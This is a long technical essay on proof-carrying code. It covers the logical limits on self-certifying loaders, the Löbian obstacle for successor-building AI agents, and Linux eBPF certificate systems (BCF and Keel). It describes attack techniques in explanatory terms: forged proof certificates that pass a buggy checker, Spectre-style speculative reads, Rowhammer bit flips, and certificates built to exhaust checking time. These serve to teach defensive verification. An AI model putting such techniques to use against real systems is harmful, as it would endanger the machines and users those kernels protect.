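The easiest solution is for the loader to pass each program and its certificate to the host instead of starting the program itself. The host then checks the certificate and starts the program. This takes little time for packet filters, whose proofs can be checked in milliseconds. It would fail for a program whose safety proof is astronomically long, even if there were a short proof that the long one exists. Weaver raises this possibility for his machine, but a producer of packet filters is unlikely to encounter it.

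The host can also let the loader start programs but have it check certificates in a weaker theory U, which T can prove sound. For example, standard set theory proves that everything PA proves about numbers is true. If T is set theory and U is PA, T can prove that every program with a certificate in U is safe, so the loader gets its own certificate. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply, because T is proving the soundness of U rather than its own.

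The drawback is that the loader rejects any program whose safety can only be proved with T's extra strength. This does not affect packet filters, because their proofs use simple arithmetic. Appel and colleagues' plan to accept type annotations in place of full proofs follows the same approach, because a type system is far weaker than higher-order logic and can be proved sound in it. Keel, a recent system for the Linux kernel, also relies on a weak logic that is proved sound in a stronger one.

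The host can also add T's soundness, the statement that whatever T proves is true, as an axiom. The resulting theory, T1, can certify a loader that accepts certificates in T. The host now has to trust T1, which anyone who trusts T will probably be willing to do. But T1 can't prove its own soundness, so to certify a loader that accepts certificates in T1, the host needs T2, which adds the soundness of T1. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* points out that one can keep repeating this.

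Strength then falls with each generation of loaders. If the host trusts T5, it can certify a loader that accepts certificates in T4. That loader can start another that accepts certificates in T3, and so on. The fifth loader accepts only certificates in T, and it can't start a further loader of the same kind.

Starting from a stronger theory makes the chain longer but probably can't make it endless. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, describes it as a well-known empirical fact that theories arising naturally in mathematics are pre-well-ordered by consistency strength, which means no sequence of them can keep getting weaker forever. This isn't a theorem, because "natural" has no precise definition, and logicians can construct unnatural theories that aren't ordered this way.

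### The Löbian obstacle

The loader's problem also arises for machines that redesign themselves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, considers an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory. The agent knows that its successor will act only on proofs, so to justify building it, the agent must also prove that an action achieves the goal whenever the theory proves that it does. This is the loader's statement with "achieves the goal" in place of "safe".

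Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but thinks they have "a nonstandard flavor", and suspects any solution will too.

His simplest suggestion is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only to prove theorems. The first agent can then check each proof before acting. Proof-carrying code divides the work the same way, since only the host can start the program.

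Weaver also suggests how a machine could act on its assistant's report without seeing the proof. He adds a term to the theory, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too, which allows the machine to act on the report.

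The step from "assertible" to "true" has moved out of the theory and into the rule for acting, which people have to write and believe in. They also need to believe more than before. Weaver proves that his method never makes a false arithmetical statement provably assertible if the original theory is sound, but consistency isn't enough. For example, if the original theory is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and it follows that every statement is. A host that followed Weaver's rule with this theory would run any program, whereas one that used the same theory but checked the certificates itself would still run only programs that never make a forbidden access.

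If the second agent must be free to act, Weaver gives each agent an unspecified number, exactly one larger than its successor's, that sets how many layers of "it is assertible that" the agent will accept. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these numbers, so no contradiction follows. Each agent can justify activating the next, although it proves only that success is assertible many times over.

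Ahrenbach removes one of the Löb conditions instead. In the logics of belief he studies, □P means "the agent believes P". He drops introspection, the rule that an agent who believes P also believes that it believes P. In its place, he requires that an agent believe P only if its other beliefs don't rule out that it knows P. Löb's theorem no longer follows, so an agent can have consistent beliefs and reason about sentences that refer to themselves. Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when such sentences are added, and he thinks any logic for humanlike reasoners must include them.

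A person can believe something without believing that they believe it, but □P ⇒ □□P is a theorem once T contains enough arithmetic to verify a calculation. The host therefore can't drop this principle without weakening the arithmetic. Logicians have built theories weak enough to prove a form of their own consistency, but some of them can't prove that any two numbers have a product, which would make them awkward for reasoning about a processor.

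*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement for proof. Its agents choose actions by expected utility, weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for agents who reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. This approach may suit an agent that has to act under uncertainty anyway, but a kernel would lose more than it gained by giving up proof, because it can check a proof about each program in a few milliseconds.

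### Limiting the length of certificates

Real hosts limit the length of the certificates they accept, and if that limit is fixed, the problem disappears. Suppose the loader rejects any certificate longer than 1,000 characters. For a given statement φ, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then φ". If φ has such a proof, T proves φ. If it doesn't, T can confirm this by checking every string within the limit, and the statement holds because its condition is false. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) calls this *small reflection* and lists it among the standard tools of the subject. Only finitely many certificates fit within the limit, so T can cover all the programs they could certify.

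Checking every string is impractical, because 64 possible characters give 64^1,000 strings of 1,000 characters, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Shorter proofs exist for a closely related statement, that a theory has no proof of a contradiction of up to n characters. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that standard theories such as PA can prove this about themselves, and that the length of the proof needed grows only as a power of n. A fixed limit therefore avoids the obstacle, but the loader needs a new certificate whenever someone raises the limit.

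An operator would probably prefer a limit that grows with the program, because longer programs need longer proofs. Critch's theorem covers this case. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch proves that if f grows fast enough and T proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) ⇒ p(k)

then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For a proof system designed to make checking easy, he expects "fast enough" to mean faster than any fixed multiple of log k. The logarithm comes in because writing down the number k takes about log k symbols, so a proof about k can hardly be shorter.

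A program is a string of bits, which we can read as a binary number k, so log k is roughly the program's length. Let p(k) mean "program k is safe", and suppose the limit on certificates grows faster than linearly with program length. If T could prove the loader safe under this limit, then by Critch's theorem it would also prove that all programs above a certain length are safe. Many of those programs are unsafe, so T would be unsound.

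Critch's theorem doesn't cover a limit of exactly ten times the program's length, but such a limit doesn't help the loader either. Someone could lengthen the unsafe program q by adding instructions that never run. If T contained a contradiction, they could turn it into a certificate for the longer q, made up of the proof of the contradiction, whose length is fixed, and a few copies of the program's text. With enough added instructions, the certificate would fit within the limit. So if T proved that the loader never starts the longer versions of q, T would again have proved that it contains no contradiction.

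### How people verify proof checkers

Researchers prove proof checkers correct. To avoid the limit set by Gödel's theorem, they work in a theory stronger than the one the checker enforces, or assume something that the checker's theory can't prove.

*Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) describes John Harrison's work to verify HOL Light, a proof assistant whose core is about 400 lines of code. HOL Light's logic includes an axiom that an infinite set exists. Harrison used the full logic to prove that the logic without this axiom is consistent. He then added a new axiom, which provides a much larger infinite set, and used the enlarged logic to prove the original one consistent. In neither case does a theory prove its own consistency. His model of the program was detailed but left out the mechanism for introducing new definitions.

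Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct down to its machine code. They used a related proof assistant, HOL4, and a compiler that had already been proved correct, which removes much of the worry about a compromised compiler beneath the checker. Their theorem is that every statement Candle accepts as proved is true, provided that a sufficiently rich universe of sets exists. HOL4 can't prove that such a universe exists, so the theorem assumes it.

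In the MetaCoq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a type checker for a large part of Coq's logic and proved it correct in Coq itself. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), they assume that every calculation allowed by Coq's typing rules eventually finishes. Coq's consistency follows from it, so Coq can't prove the assumption unless Coq is inconsistent.

Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean (2024) is a complete checker for the proof assistant Lean 4, written in Lean. It could check Lean's main mathematical library and ran 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own checker. The proof that it follows Lean's rules was still in progress. To show that the rules themselves are sound, Carneiro relies on a model he built earlier. The model uses standard set theory with added axioms for *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist.

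Proofs that a proof assistant is reliable would not convince someone who doubts set theory, because they assume at least as much as they establish. They are useful because the logic of a proof assistant is less likely to be wrong than the program that implements it. The bug in Coq that confused two cases of a large data type was a programming mistake, and trying to prove that the program follows the rules would have exposed it.

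Proving that the stronger theory is consistent would require a theory that is stronger still, so in practice people stop at an assumption they are willing to accept. They accept set theory because its axioms seem true of sets as mathematicians understand them, and because about a century of heavy use has produced no contradiction. They accept a host's rules about memory and arithmetic because people have read the rules, tested them against the hardware and perhaps derived them from a simpler description of the machine.

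A proof in the host's own theory that the host is reliable would not be evidence of its reliability, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. For example, the unrestricted schoolbook rule for subtraction would make the theory inconsistent and so give the host such a proof. If the designer corrected the rule and the theory became consistent, the host would no longer have that proof.

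## Proof-carrying code in the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel through eBPF to filter packets, trace faults or enforce security rules. A part of the kernel called the *eBPF verifier* analyses each program and tries to establish that it is safe, without a proof supplied with the program. Researchers are now trying to add certificates for the safe programs that the verifier rejects.

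### How the verifier works

An eBPF program arrives as bytecode, which is instructions for a virtual machine. The verifier has to establish that the program accesses only the memory it is allowed to and that it finishes on every input. If the verifier succeeds, the kernel translates the program into machine code and runs it without most of the checks an interpreter would make.

The verifier follows the paths through the program without running it. It doesn't have the program's input, so it records which values each register could hold. It stores both an interval from the lowest to the highest possible value and a list of the register's bits, each marked 0, 1 or unknown. If a program reads a byte and multiplies it by 4, the interval is 0 to 1,020, and the last two bits are both 0. When the program tests a register, the verifier narrows the interval on each branch. For a pointer, it records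 which object the pointer refers to and an interval for the offset. Before each memory access, it checks that the access would stay inside the object for every offset in the interval.

Every value a register can hold lies within these limits, but the limits may also include values that never occur. A correct verifier of this kind never accepts an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones.

The verifier's main weakness is that it describes each register separately. It can record that two registers each lie between 0 and 800, but not that they always add up to 800. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, attributes many rejections to this. In the kernel mailing list discussion that followed, Sun described a program that uses a system call's number as an index into a table of 501 bytes. The program copies the number's lower 32 bits to another register and tests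 that the copy is at most 499. Later it clears all but the lowest nine bits of the original and uses the result as the index. The index can't exceed 499 either, but the verifier applied that limit only to the copy. Nine bits can hold numbers up to 511, so the verifier rejects the program.

Developers often struggle to find the cause of a rejection. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where the verifier stopped, not where the program lost a fact needed for acceptance. In Sun's example, the verifier stopped at instruction 142, but the test that makes the access safe is at instruction 44. The developer may not have made a mistake. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, point out that a small change in the compiler's output can cause a rejection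 even if the program still does the same thing.

### Two stack traces in one buffer

A stack trace is a list of the functions that are in progress at some moment. A program that looks for performance problems might save two of them, one for the user's program and one for the kernel, in a single buffer of 800 bytes. Sun and Su, in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, used such a program as an example in a 2024 talk. In a more readable notation, it does this:

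```
u := get_stack(buffer, 800)             user trace, at the start
if u < 0, return
k := get_stack(buffer + u, 800 − u)     kernel trace, in the space left over
```

The kernel function `get_stack` takes an address and a maximum length. It writes at most that many bytes and returns the number it wrote, or a negative number if it fails. After the test on the second line, u is between 0 and 800. The second trace starts at byte u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends no later than byte 800.

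The verifier computes an interval for the start and another for the length, and then adds the two:

| Quantity | True value | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second trace | u | 0 to 800 |
| Greatest length of the second trace | 800 − u | 0 to 800 |
| Furthest end of the second trace | always 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

To reach byte 1,600, the trace would have to start at 800 and be 800 bytes long, which would require u to be both 800 and 0. The intervals don't exclude this combination, so the verifier rejects the program.

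The kernel could adopt a more precise analysis that tracks relations between registers, but this would be slower and add complicated code to the part of the kernel that has to be correct.

### Refuting the failure

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich presented a different solution, the *eBPF Certificate Framework* (BCF), at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2025. Sun posted it as a set of kernel patches that November. The verifier works as before until one of its checks fails. Instead of rejecting the program, the kernel then does the following:

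1. It goes back along the current path to find the instructions that affected the failed check.
2. It goes through those instructions again and records an exact expression for each register, such as 800 − u, instead of an interval.
3. It builds a formula that means "the program takes this path, and the check fails".
4. It pauses and sends the formula to user space, where ordinary programs run. A solver there tries to prove that the formula can never be true.
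5. It checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the verifier corrects its interval, or drops the path if the program can't take it, and continues.

If P stands for the conditions under which the program takes the path and C for the safety check, the formula is P ∧ ¬C, where ¬ means "not". If no values make it true, C holds whenever P does. Showing this is equivalent to proving the verification condition P ⇒ C, but BCF uses the negated form because the solvers it relies on work by refutation. The formula covers one check on one path, whereas Necula and Lee's condition covered a whole program. As in their design, the host computes the formula itself from the code it is about to run.

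BCF uses cvc5, an *SMT solver*. Such a program takes a formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver. According to Sun, such solvers have over 500,000 lines of code, while BCF's checker has about 5,000.

For the two stack traces, the kernel's formula is that u is between 0 and 800 and the second trace ends after byte 800. Cai and colleagues set out cvc5's proof, which has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its main line is:

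1. The second trace starts at byte u. (Twenty steps, which remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.)
2. u + (800 − u) = 800, so the trace ends at byte 800.
3. 800 is not greater than 800.
4. The formula requires the trace to end after byte 800. (Assumed.)
5. Contradiction. (From 2, 3 and 4.)

Some certificates show that the program can't reach a dangerous instruction at all. In Sun's example, a program takes a random 32-bit number and shifts it right by 31 places, filling the empty places with copies of the sign bit, which gives 0 or −1. It then combines this with −134, keeping a 1 only in the bit positions where both numbers have one, which gives 0 or −134. If the result were −136, the program would read a register that it has never set. That can't happen, but the verifier treats the bits as independent, and some combination of them gives −136, so it rejects the program. The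 proof that cvc5 produced for this path has 715 steps and 17,244 bytes because it has to justify each small rewriting of the formula, though a person needs only a few lines to see the point.

BCF's checker has 50 rules. Sun notes that two would be enough in theory: one that breaks arithmetic down into operations on single bits and one that combines the resulting logical statements. The other rules make the proofs shorter.

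### How many programs it recovers

Sun reports that BCF could verify 403 of 512 programs that Linux had rejected, or 79%. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), who helps maintain eBPF, asked about the sample. He had seen about 1,500 program files in Sun's online collection, and many of the failures looked similar to him. Sun answered that the collection had 1,588 files, some of them compiled from the same source code with different compilers or settings. He had counted files as duplicates if the verifier did the same amount of work on them, which left 512.

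The programs come from widely used projects such as Calico and Cilium, which manage networks, so the rejections are realistic. But because the sample contains many versions of the same programs, we can't infer from the 79% how often a developer with a rejected program would benefit.

Linux doesn't appear to have adopted BCF. Sun posted the patches as a request for comments, and Starovoitov wrote that his reply was "not a review yet". When Cai and colleagues tested their own checker in 2026, they had to add BCF's patches to Linux 6.19 themselves. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for that October's Linux Plumbers Conference, still describes a kernel that both finds and checks its own safety arguments. If adopted, Sun's patches would turn the feature on only for privileged users.

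### Making the proofs in advance

BCF needs a solver when the user loads the program. *Proof-Carrying BPF*, which Yalu Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte of Rutgers University presented in 2026, moves this work to the compiler. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier in user space, finds the checks that will fail, uses cvc5 to prove the formulas, and stores the certificates in the program file. The kernel can then check the certificates without stopping to obtain a proof.

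| | eBPF Certificate Framework | Proof-Carrying BPF |
|---|---|---|
| When the solver runs | while the kernel loads the program | when the developer compiles the program |
| Where it runs | in user space on the host | on the developer's machine |
| How the producer gets the formula | the kernel sends it | a copy of the verifier predicts it |

Proof-Carrying BPF is closer to the original method, in which the certificate travels with the program. It suits small machines that have no room for a solver, and a developer learns about a missing proof before shipping the program. However, the copy of the verifier has to match the one on the host. If the host runs a different version of Linux, its verifier may fail at a different check and require a proof that the compiler didn't generate. The kernel would then reject a safe program.

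### Thirteen bugs in the checker

Both systems depend on the proof checker in the kernel. Cai, Nagarakatte and their colleague Tung-Che Chang set out to describe BCF's checker in the proof assistant Lean and prove it sound. In the process, they found 13 bugs:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Steps that the checker accepted without checking | 1 |
| Proof rules that are false | 6 |
| Missing checks on what a rule receives | 4 |
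| Other memory errors | 2 |

Unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the certificates for 361 of BCF's test programs, and the proof about the two stack traces contains at least one. Normal use would not reveal the bug, because cvc5 writes only correct steps.

Some of the bugs let the researchers forge certificates, and a kernel with BCF's checker accepted them. One forged certificate worked for every formula, including formulas that are plainly true for some values. With such a certificate, a program could pass a safety check that it should fail.

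Sun had tested the checker on proofs from cvc5 and reported that tools for detecting memory errors found none. Those tests show that the checker handles the solver's proofs, but an attacker can submit a proof that didn't come from a solver. Sun also argues that the checker is easier to maintain than the verifier because its rules are independent, so a developer can understand or add one without thinking about the others. The rules can be read separately, but a single false rule makes it possible to refute any formula, even if all the others are correct.

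### A product that wraps around

One of the false rules is about multiplication. If a is positive, then for ordinary whole numbers

y × a < x × a exactly when y < x

A solver can use this to replace a comparison of two products with one that contains no multiplication and is much easier to reason about. The full rule also covers negative numbers and zero.

The rule can fail when results wrap around. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127, so a result of 128 becomes −128. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, then 64 × 2 becomes −128 and 0 × 2 is 0. The left side of the rule is then −128 < 0, which is true, but the right side is 64 < 0, which is false, so the two sides are not equivalent.

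The rule needs a condition that the multiplication uses enough bits to hold the products. Multiplying a w-bit number by a v-bit number can give a result of w + v bits, so the multiplication must use at least that many. With 16 bits, 64 × 2 is 128 and the rule holds. BCF's checker lacked this condition, which Cai and colleagues discovered when they tried and failed to prove the rule in Lean. Necula and Lee had to restrict their subtraction rule for the same reason.

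People reasoning by hand can easily overlook wraparound in unsigned subtraction. In his reply to Starovoitov, Sun analysed a program that subtracts 4 from a number n between 0 and 255. On one path, the result is at least 2 when read as an unsigned number. Sun concluded that n is at least 6, so a later branch for n = 0 can never run. But 0 − 4 wraps around to 4,294,967,292, which is also at least 2, so this condition doesn't exclude n = 0. BCF's formulas use the processor's own arithmetic, so a solver would not derive n ≥ 6 from them.

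### A checker with its own proof

Cai and colleagues replaced BCF's checker with one called Keel, which accepts the same certificates. They built it in two parts so they could reason about logic and C separately.

The first part is a checker written as a mathematical function in Lean. Lean has unlimited memory in principle, so this version doesn't have to handle pointers or failed allocations. The researchers proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, no values make the kernel's formula true. Their proof follows the certificate step by step, showing that any values that make the formula true also make every conclusion so far true. The researchers showed that each of the 50 rules preserves this property. A valid certificate ends with "false", which no values make true, so no values can make the formula true either. Lean's logic can prove this because it is much stronger than the certificates'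 logic, which covers only fixed-width numbers and has no "for every".

One of the 50 rules applies an equation from a table, such as "x > y is the same as y < x". Keel's table has 164 entries, each with its own proof. The researchers proved once that the rule is safe to use with any table of true equations, so a developer who adds an equation has to prove only that equation. When they tried this with 13 new equations, the median equation took 35 lines of Lean, and none required a change to the C functions.

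The kernel can't run Lean programs, so the second part is a checker in C, with about 6,600 lines in 174 functions. Cai and colleagues wrote it in EmbC, a small subset of C that they defined inside Lean. Like Necula and Lee's abstract machine, the EmbC machine gets stuck when a program does something forbidden, such as reading outside an array, dividing by zero or using memory after freeing it. It also gets stuck if a program requests memory and uses the answer without testing whether the request failed. The researchers proved three things about the C checker:

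- It never gets stuck, whatever certificate it receives and whichever requests to the kernel fail.
- It frees all the memory it has used and leaves the rest of the kernel's memory unchanged.
- It accepts a certificate only if the Lean checker accepts it.

The C checker may reject a certificate that the Lean version would accept, for example because the kernel has run out of memory.

Proving that the C code matches the Lean checker took much more work than the mathematics. That proof has 52,398 lines, about eight for every line of C.

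### Certificates that cost too much

Someone can disable the machine by sending a certificate that takes hours to check or fills the kernel's memory during checking, even if the checker rejects it.

Sun (2025), in *bpf: Add bcf_checker top-level workflow*, limits certificates to 8 megabytes, describes checking as a single scan of the proof, and says that a proof of that size takes about three seconds to check. But a single scan can still be slow, because one step can take a long time. Certificates store each expression once and refer back to it wherever it occurs again. Suppose a certificate starts with one expression and adds 30 more, each the sum of two copies of the one before. The file is tiny, but the last expression, written out in full, contains 2^30 (about a billion) copies of the first. A checker that goes through every copy would take far longer than the file's size suggests.

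Keel stores each expression once, so it can check whether two expressions are equal by comparing their positions in memory. It has separate budgets for time and memory, both proportional to the size of the input. Before any operation whose use of time or memory depends on the input, the checker subtracts the amount needed from the corresponding budget. If too little remains, it rejects the certificate.

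The budgets also make the time limit easier to prove. Suppose the checker starts with W units of time and each unit allows at most R basic steps. The checker then takes at most R × W steps, plus a fixed amount of other work. W grows in proportion to the size of the input, so the total does too. The researchers did not have to show that no certificate can make Keel's search tables slow, because a certificate that slows every search only uses up its budget sooner. The proof of the time limit took another 12,863 lines.

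### How Keel compares

Cai and colleagues ran both checkers on BCF's own test files:

| | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Program files loaded, out of 1,588 | 1,226 | 1,226 |
| Separate certificates accepted, out of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Median time for the largest 1.4% of certificates | 110 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Peak memory, median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |
| Peak memory, largest certificate | 8.48 MB | 9.54 MB |

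The two kernels gave the same verdict on every program file. Keel accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker rejected because it couldn't evaluate certain operations on constants. Keel rejected the forged certificates. The researchers also randomly altered existing certificates to produce 64 million new ones, none of which made Keel crash, hang or leak memory.

In total, Keel checked certificates 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker inside the kernel. Most certificates are small, and 98.6% of them take 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker, so few users would notice a difference. The gap grows with the size of the certificate. Most of the improvement comes from storing each expression only once. Removing the budgets made the ten largest certificates only 2% faster to check.

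### What the kernel still has to trust

Keel removes BCF's proof rules and checker from the trusted base. According to Cai and colleagues, these parts remain:

- the eBPF verifier, which builds the formula;
- the definition of fixed-width arithmetic in Lean;
- the definition of EmbC and the descriptions of the seven kernel functions that Keel calls;
- a printer of 268 lines, which turns the EmbC program into ordinary C;
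- the C compiler.

They also rely on Lean to check the proofs correctly. To test their definition of EmbC, they proved that it agrees with the definition of C used by CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof.

The researchers used AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to help write the proofs. They chose the design and the theorems themselves. Lean checked every proof, so they didn't have to trust the tools to reason correctly. But the tools also helped write the printer, which no proof covers, so someone has to read its 268 lines.

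The verifier is the largest risk on the list. BCF requires a certificate only when the verifier can't show that something is safe. If a bug makes the verifier accept an unsafe program, the kernel never requires a proof, so even a perfect checker would not catch the error. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that Daniel Xu examined the changes to the verifier's main file between Linux 6.3 and 6.13. Of the changes that touched only that file, at least 73 fixed bugs, though not every bug would have let an unsafe program through. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) spent four years checking how the verifier computes its intervals and known bits. They found operations that give wrong results on their own, although a later step corrects those results.

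BCF therefore uses proofs to let the kernel accept more programs, whereas Necula and Lee used them to keep the trusted base small. BCF also adds a proof checker to the verifier, which the kernel already had to trust.

*Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) addresses bugs in the verifier with a separate system that enforces the verifier's conclusions while the program runs. The prototype reduces the amount of trusted code by a factor of 4.5 and slows programs by 1.2% on average. This brings back a small amount of the run-time overhead that proof-carrying code avoids.

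### Certificates for whole programs

Other researchers want to use certificates for everything the verifier checks. Exoverifier, an early project of this kind, used general proofs in Lean. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs became very large and that the project ended. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, the programmer annotates the source code. VEP's tools verify the annotated program in user space, and a small checker then examines the annotated bytecode.

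Martin Fink and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich want to avoid both large proofs and handwritten annotations. Their tool analyses the program in user space, finds the loop invariants and puts them in the certificate. For a loop that reads a packet, the invariant might relate the loop counter to the current position in the packet and the packet's end. The kernel checks the invariant as Necula's host did for the list-summing function. The current verifier isn't given the invariant, so it often has to go through a loop many times.

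The Munich group has a prototype that handles some eBPF programs, including some with loops. In early experiments, certificate checking performed best relative to the existing verifier on larger programs, where the verifier has many paths to explore. Fink calls these results preliminary.

A certificate for a whole program has to prove that the program obeys the whole safety policy, but Linux's rules are spread through the verifier's code rather than written down in one place. They cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it must release, and they change with the kernel. Fink treats it as an open question whether anyone can write these rules as a separate policy and keep it up to date.

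## What a valid certificate leaves open

If a host's checker is correct and the processor behaves like the host's model of it, a program with a valid certificate obeys the host's written policy in every run that starts under the published conditions. The program can still do harm if the policy permits it, if the host breaks its own conditions, or if the processor does something that the model leaves out. Some things that people want from a program, such as keeping a secret, also don't fit the form of an ordinary verification condition.

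### Policies that permit too much

The postcondition of Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy is "true", so a filter may return any answer. A producer could send a two-instruction filter that puts 0 in the result register and returns. If 0 means "reject", this filter drops every packet. Its verification condition is "precondition ⇒ true", which takes one step to prove. The filter doesn't harm the kernel, which is all the policy protects, but a user who relies on it to watch for intruders won't see any packets.

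A policy can also fail to protect the host that published it. Necula and Lee suggest that the entries in their kernel table might represent file descriptors. Their example program adds 1 to its data word whenever the tag allows a write. If the word holds descriptor 3, the certified program changes it to 4, which may stand for someone else's file. The table's precondition allows this change because it restricts which addresses the program may write to, but not which values.

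The host can fix this by adding a condition on the value. Necula does so in his textbook policy for lists, where a program may write to the second word of a list cell only if the new value is 0 or the address of another list cell. A postcondition can similarly restrict the filter's answer. If the filter should accept all IP packets, the postcondition could require a nonzero result exactly when the packet's type field contains the number for IP, and the two-instruction filter would then have no certificate.

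But someone has to write the longer policy, and they can get it wrong. For example, if a sorting routine's postcondition requires only ascending order, a routine that overwrites every element with 0 satisfies it. Designers can look for such omissions by trying to certify programs that should fail, but they will find only the omissions they think to test for.

### Empty guarantees

If the host calls a program in a state that doesn't satisfy the precondition, the certificate no longer guarantees anything. NVD's *CVE-2024-56702 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a similar mistake in Linux. An eBPF program can attach to a tracepoint, a marked place in the kernel's code, and receive pointers to kernel data there. The eBPF verifier assumed that the pointers passed to one kind of tracepoint program were never null, but some of them were. A careful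 programmer might have written:

```
if p = 0, return
v := word at p
```

Because of the false assumption, the verifier treated the test as unnecessary and deleted it. The program had been safe as written, but without the test the load could crash the kernel. The verifier used no certificate, but a certifying compiler that relied on a false precondition could make the same mistake, since it removes checks it can prove redundant.

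Linux developers changed the verifier to treat these pointers as possibly null. Programs may still read through them without checking for null first, and the kernel now handles such reads safely. According to NVD, a program can also pass one of these pointers to a kernel function that expects a valid address, a related problem the developers left for later.

A host can test simple preconditions before each call. Comparing a packet's length with 64 takes only an instruction or two. Testing a precondition about every cell in a long list would take much longer, so someone has to verify the host's own code instead.

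Contradictory axioms make the guarantee worthless even if the host meets every precondition. Suppose one axiom forbids writing to address 0, and another, meant for a shared buffer, allows a program to write to every multiple of 8 below 4,096. The author of the buffer axiom forgot that 0 is a multiple of 8. Now let F be any formula:

1. wr(0) or F. (The buffer axiom implies wr(0).)
2. F. (From 1, because the other axiom rules out wr(0).)

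F could be wr(a), the claim that address a is writable, for any address a. A mistake about one address therefore lets a producer certify a program that overwrites the whole kernel.

A contradictory precondition also makes every program certifiable, because "precondition ⇒ VC" is true whenever the precondition is false. To rule this out, the designer needs to find one state that satisfies the precondition. For the packet-filter policy, a 64-byte packet at address 4096 with scratch memory at address 8192 is enough. To rule out contradictory axioms, the designer can describe a situation in which all of them are true, or derive them from a definition of the machine, as Appel proposed.

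### What the processor does outside the model

Necula and Lee's abstract machine has no pipeline, cache, timing or interrupts. Leaving them out seemed harmless in 1996, because they don't change the results a program computes. But the Spectre attacks, published in 2018, use the pipeline and cache to read memory that a program isn't allowed to read.

Suppose a program uses a number i from a packet to look up a byte in a 64-byte array at address a, then uses that byte to look up another in a table at address b:

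```
if i ≥ 64, return
v := byte at a + i
w := byte at b + 64 × v
```

The program has a valid certificate if the policy allows it to read the array and the 16,384 bytes of the table. After the test, i is less than 64, so the array read is safe. The byte v is at most 255, so the table read is safe too.

A modern processor guesses the result of the test from earlier runs and continues before the test finishes, which is called *speculative execution*. An attacker first sends many packets with a small i, so that the processor will guess that the program continues. The attacker then sends a packet with a large i. The processor reads a byte from outside the array and uses it to read from the table before it detects that the guess was wrong. It discards v and w, but the part of the table that it fetched stays in the cache. If the attacker can measure how long it takes to read each part of the table,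 the fastest part reveals the secret byte.

The safety theorem still holds for the abstract machine, which finishes each branch before it starts the next instruction. But it doesn't guarantee that the real processor will never read a forbidden address, even temporarily.

A richer model can include speculation. At each branch, the abstract machine may take the wrong path for a limited number of instructions, then restore its registers and memory. The producer then has to prove that the read from the array is safe even if i is 64 or more, which is impossible for the program above. If the program first keeps only the lowest six bits of i, the index can't exceed 63 on either path, and the proof no longer depends on the branch. This adds one instruction. But the model covers only the kinds of prediction that its designer included, and processors also predict other things, such as where a function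 will return.

Rowhammer breaks an even more basic assumption, that reading memory doesn't change it. Appel's definition of the load instruction includes this assumption as the line m′ = m. But memory chips store bits as small electric charges, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the neighboring rows until a bit flips. A program that reads only permitted addresses can therefore still change a word it isn't allowed to write.

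Chips typically refresh each row every 64 milliseconds, so an attacker has to fit thousands of reads into that time. A 28-instruction filter that runs 1,000 times a second executes fewer than 2,000 instructions between refreshes, which is probably too few for an attack. A program with a loop can execute far more. A designer could add a limit on repeated reads to the abstract machine, but the safe limit varies from chip to chip, and they would need to know which addresses are physically next to each other. It is more practical to reduce the risk in hardware, for example by refreshing rows more often.

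Some timing properties are easier to model. Necula argues that a host could check that an interrupt routine finishes within a given number of instructions, or that a program can draw video frames fast enough. The abstract machine needs only a counter to limit the number of instructions. The frame rate also depends on how long each instruction takes, and a load from main memory can take about a hundred times as long as one from the cache. The host would therefore need a model of the cache or a very cautious estimate.

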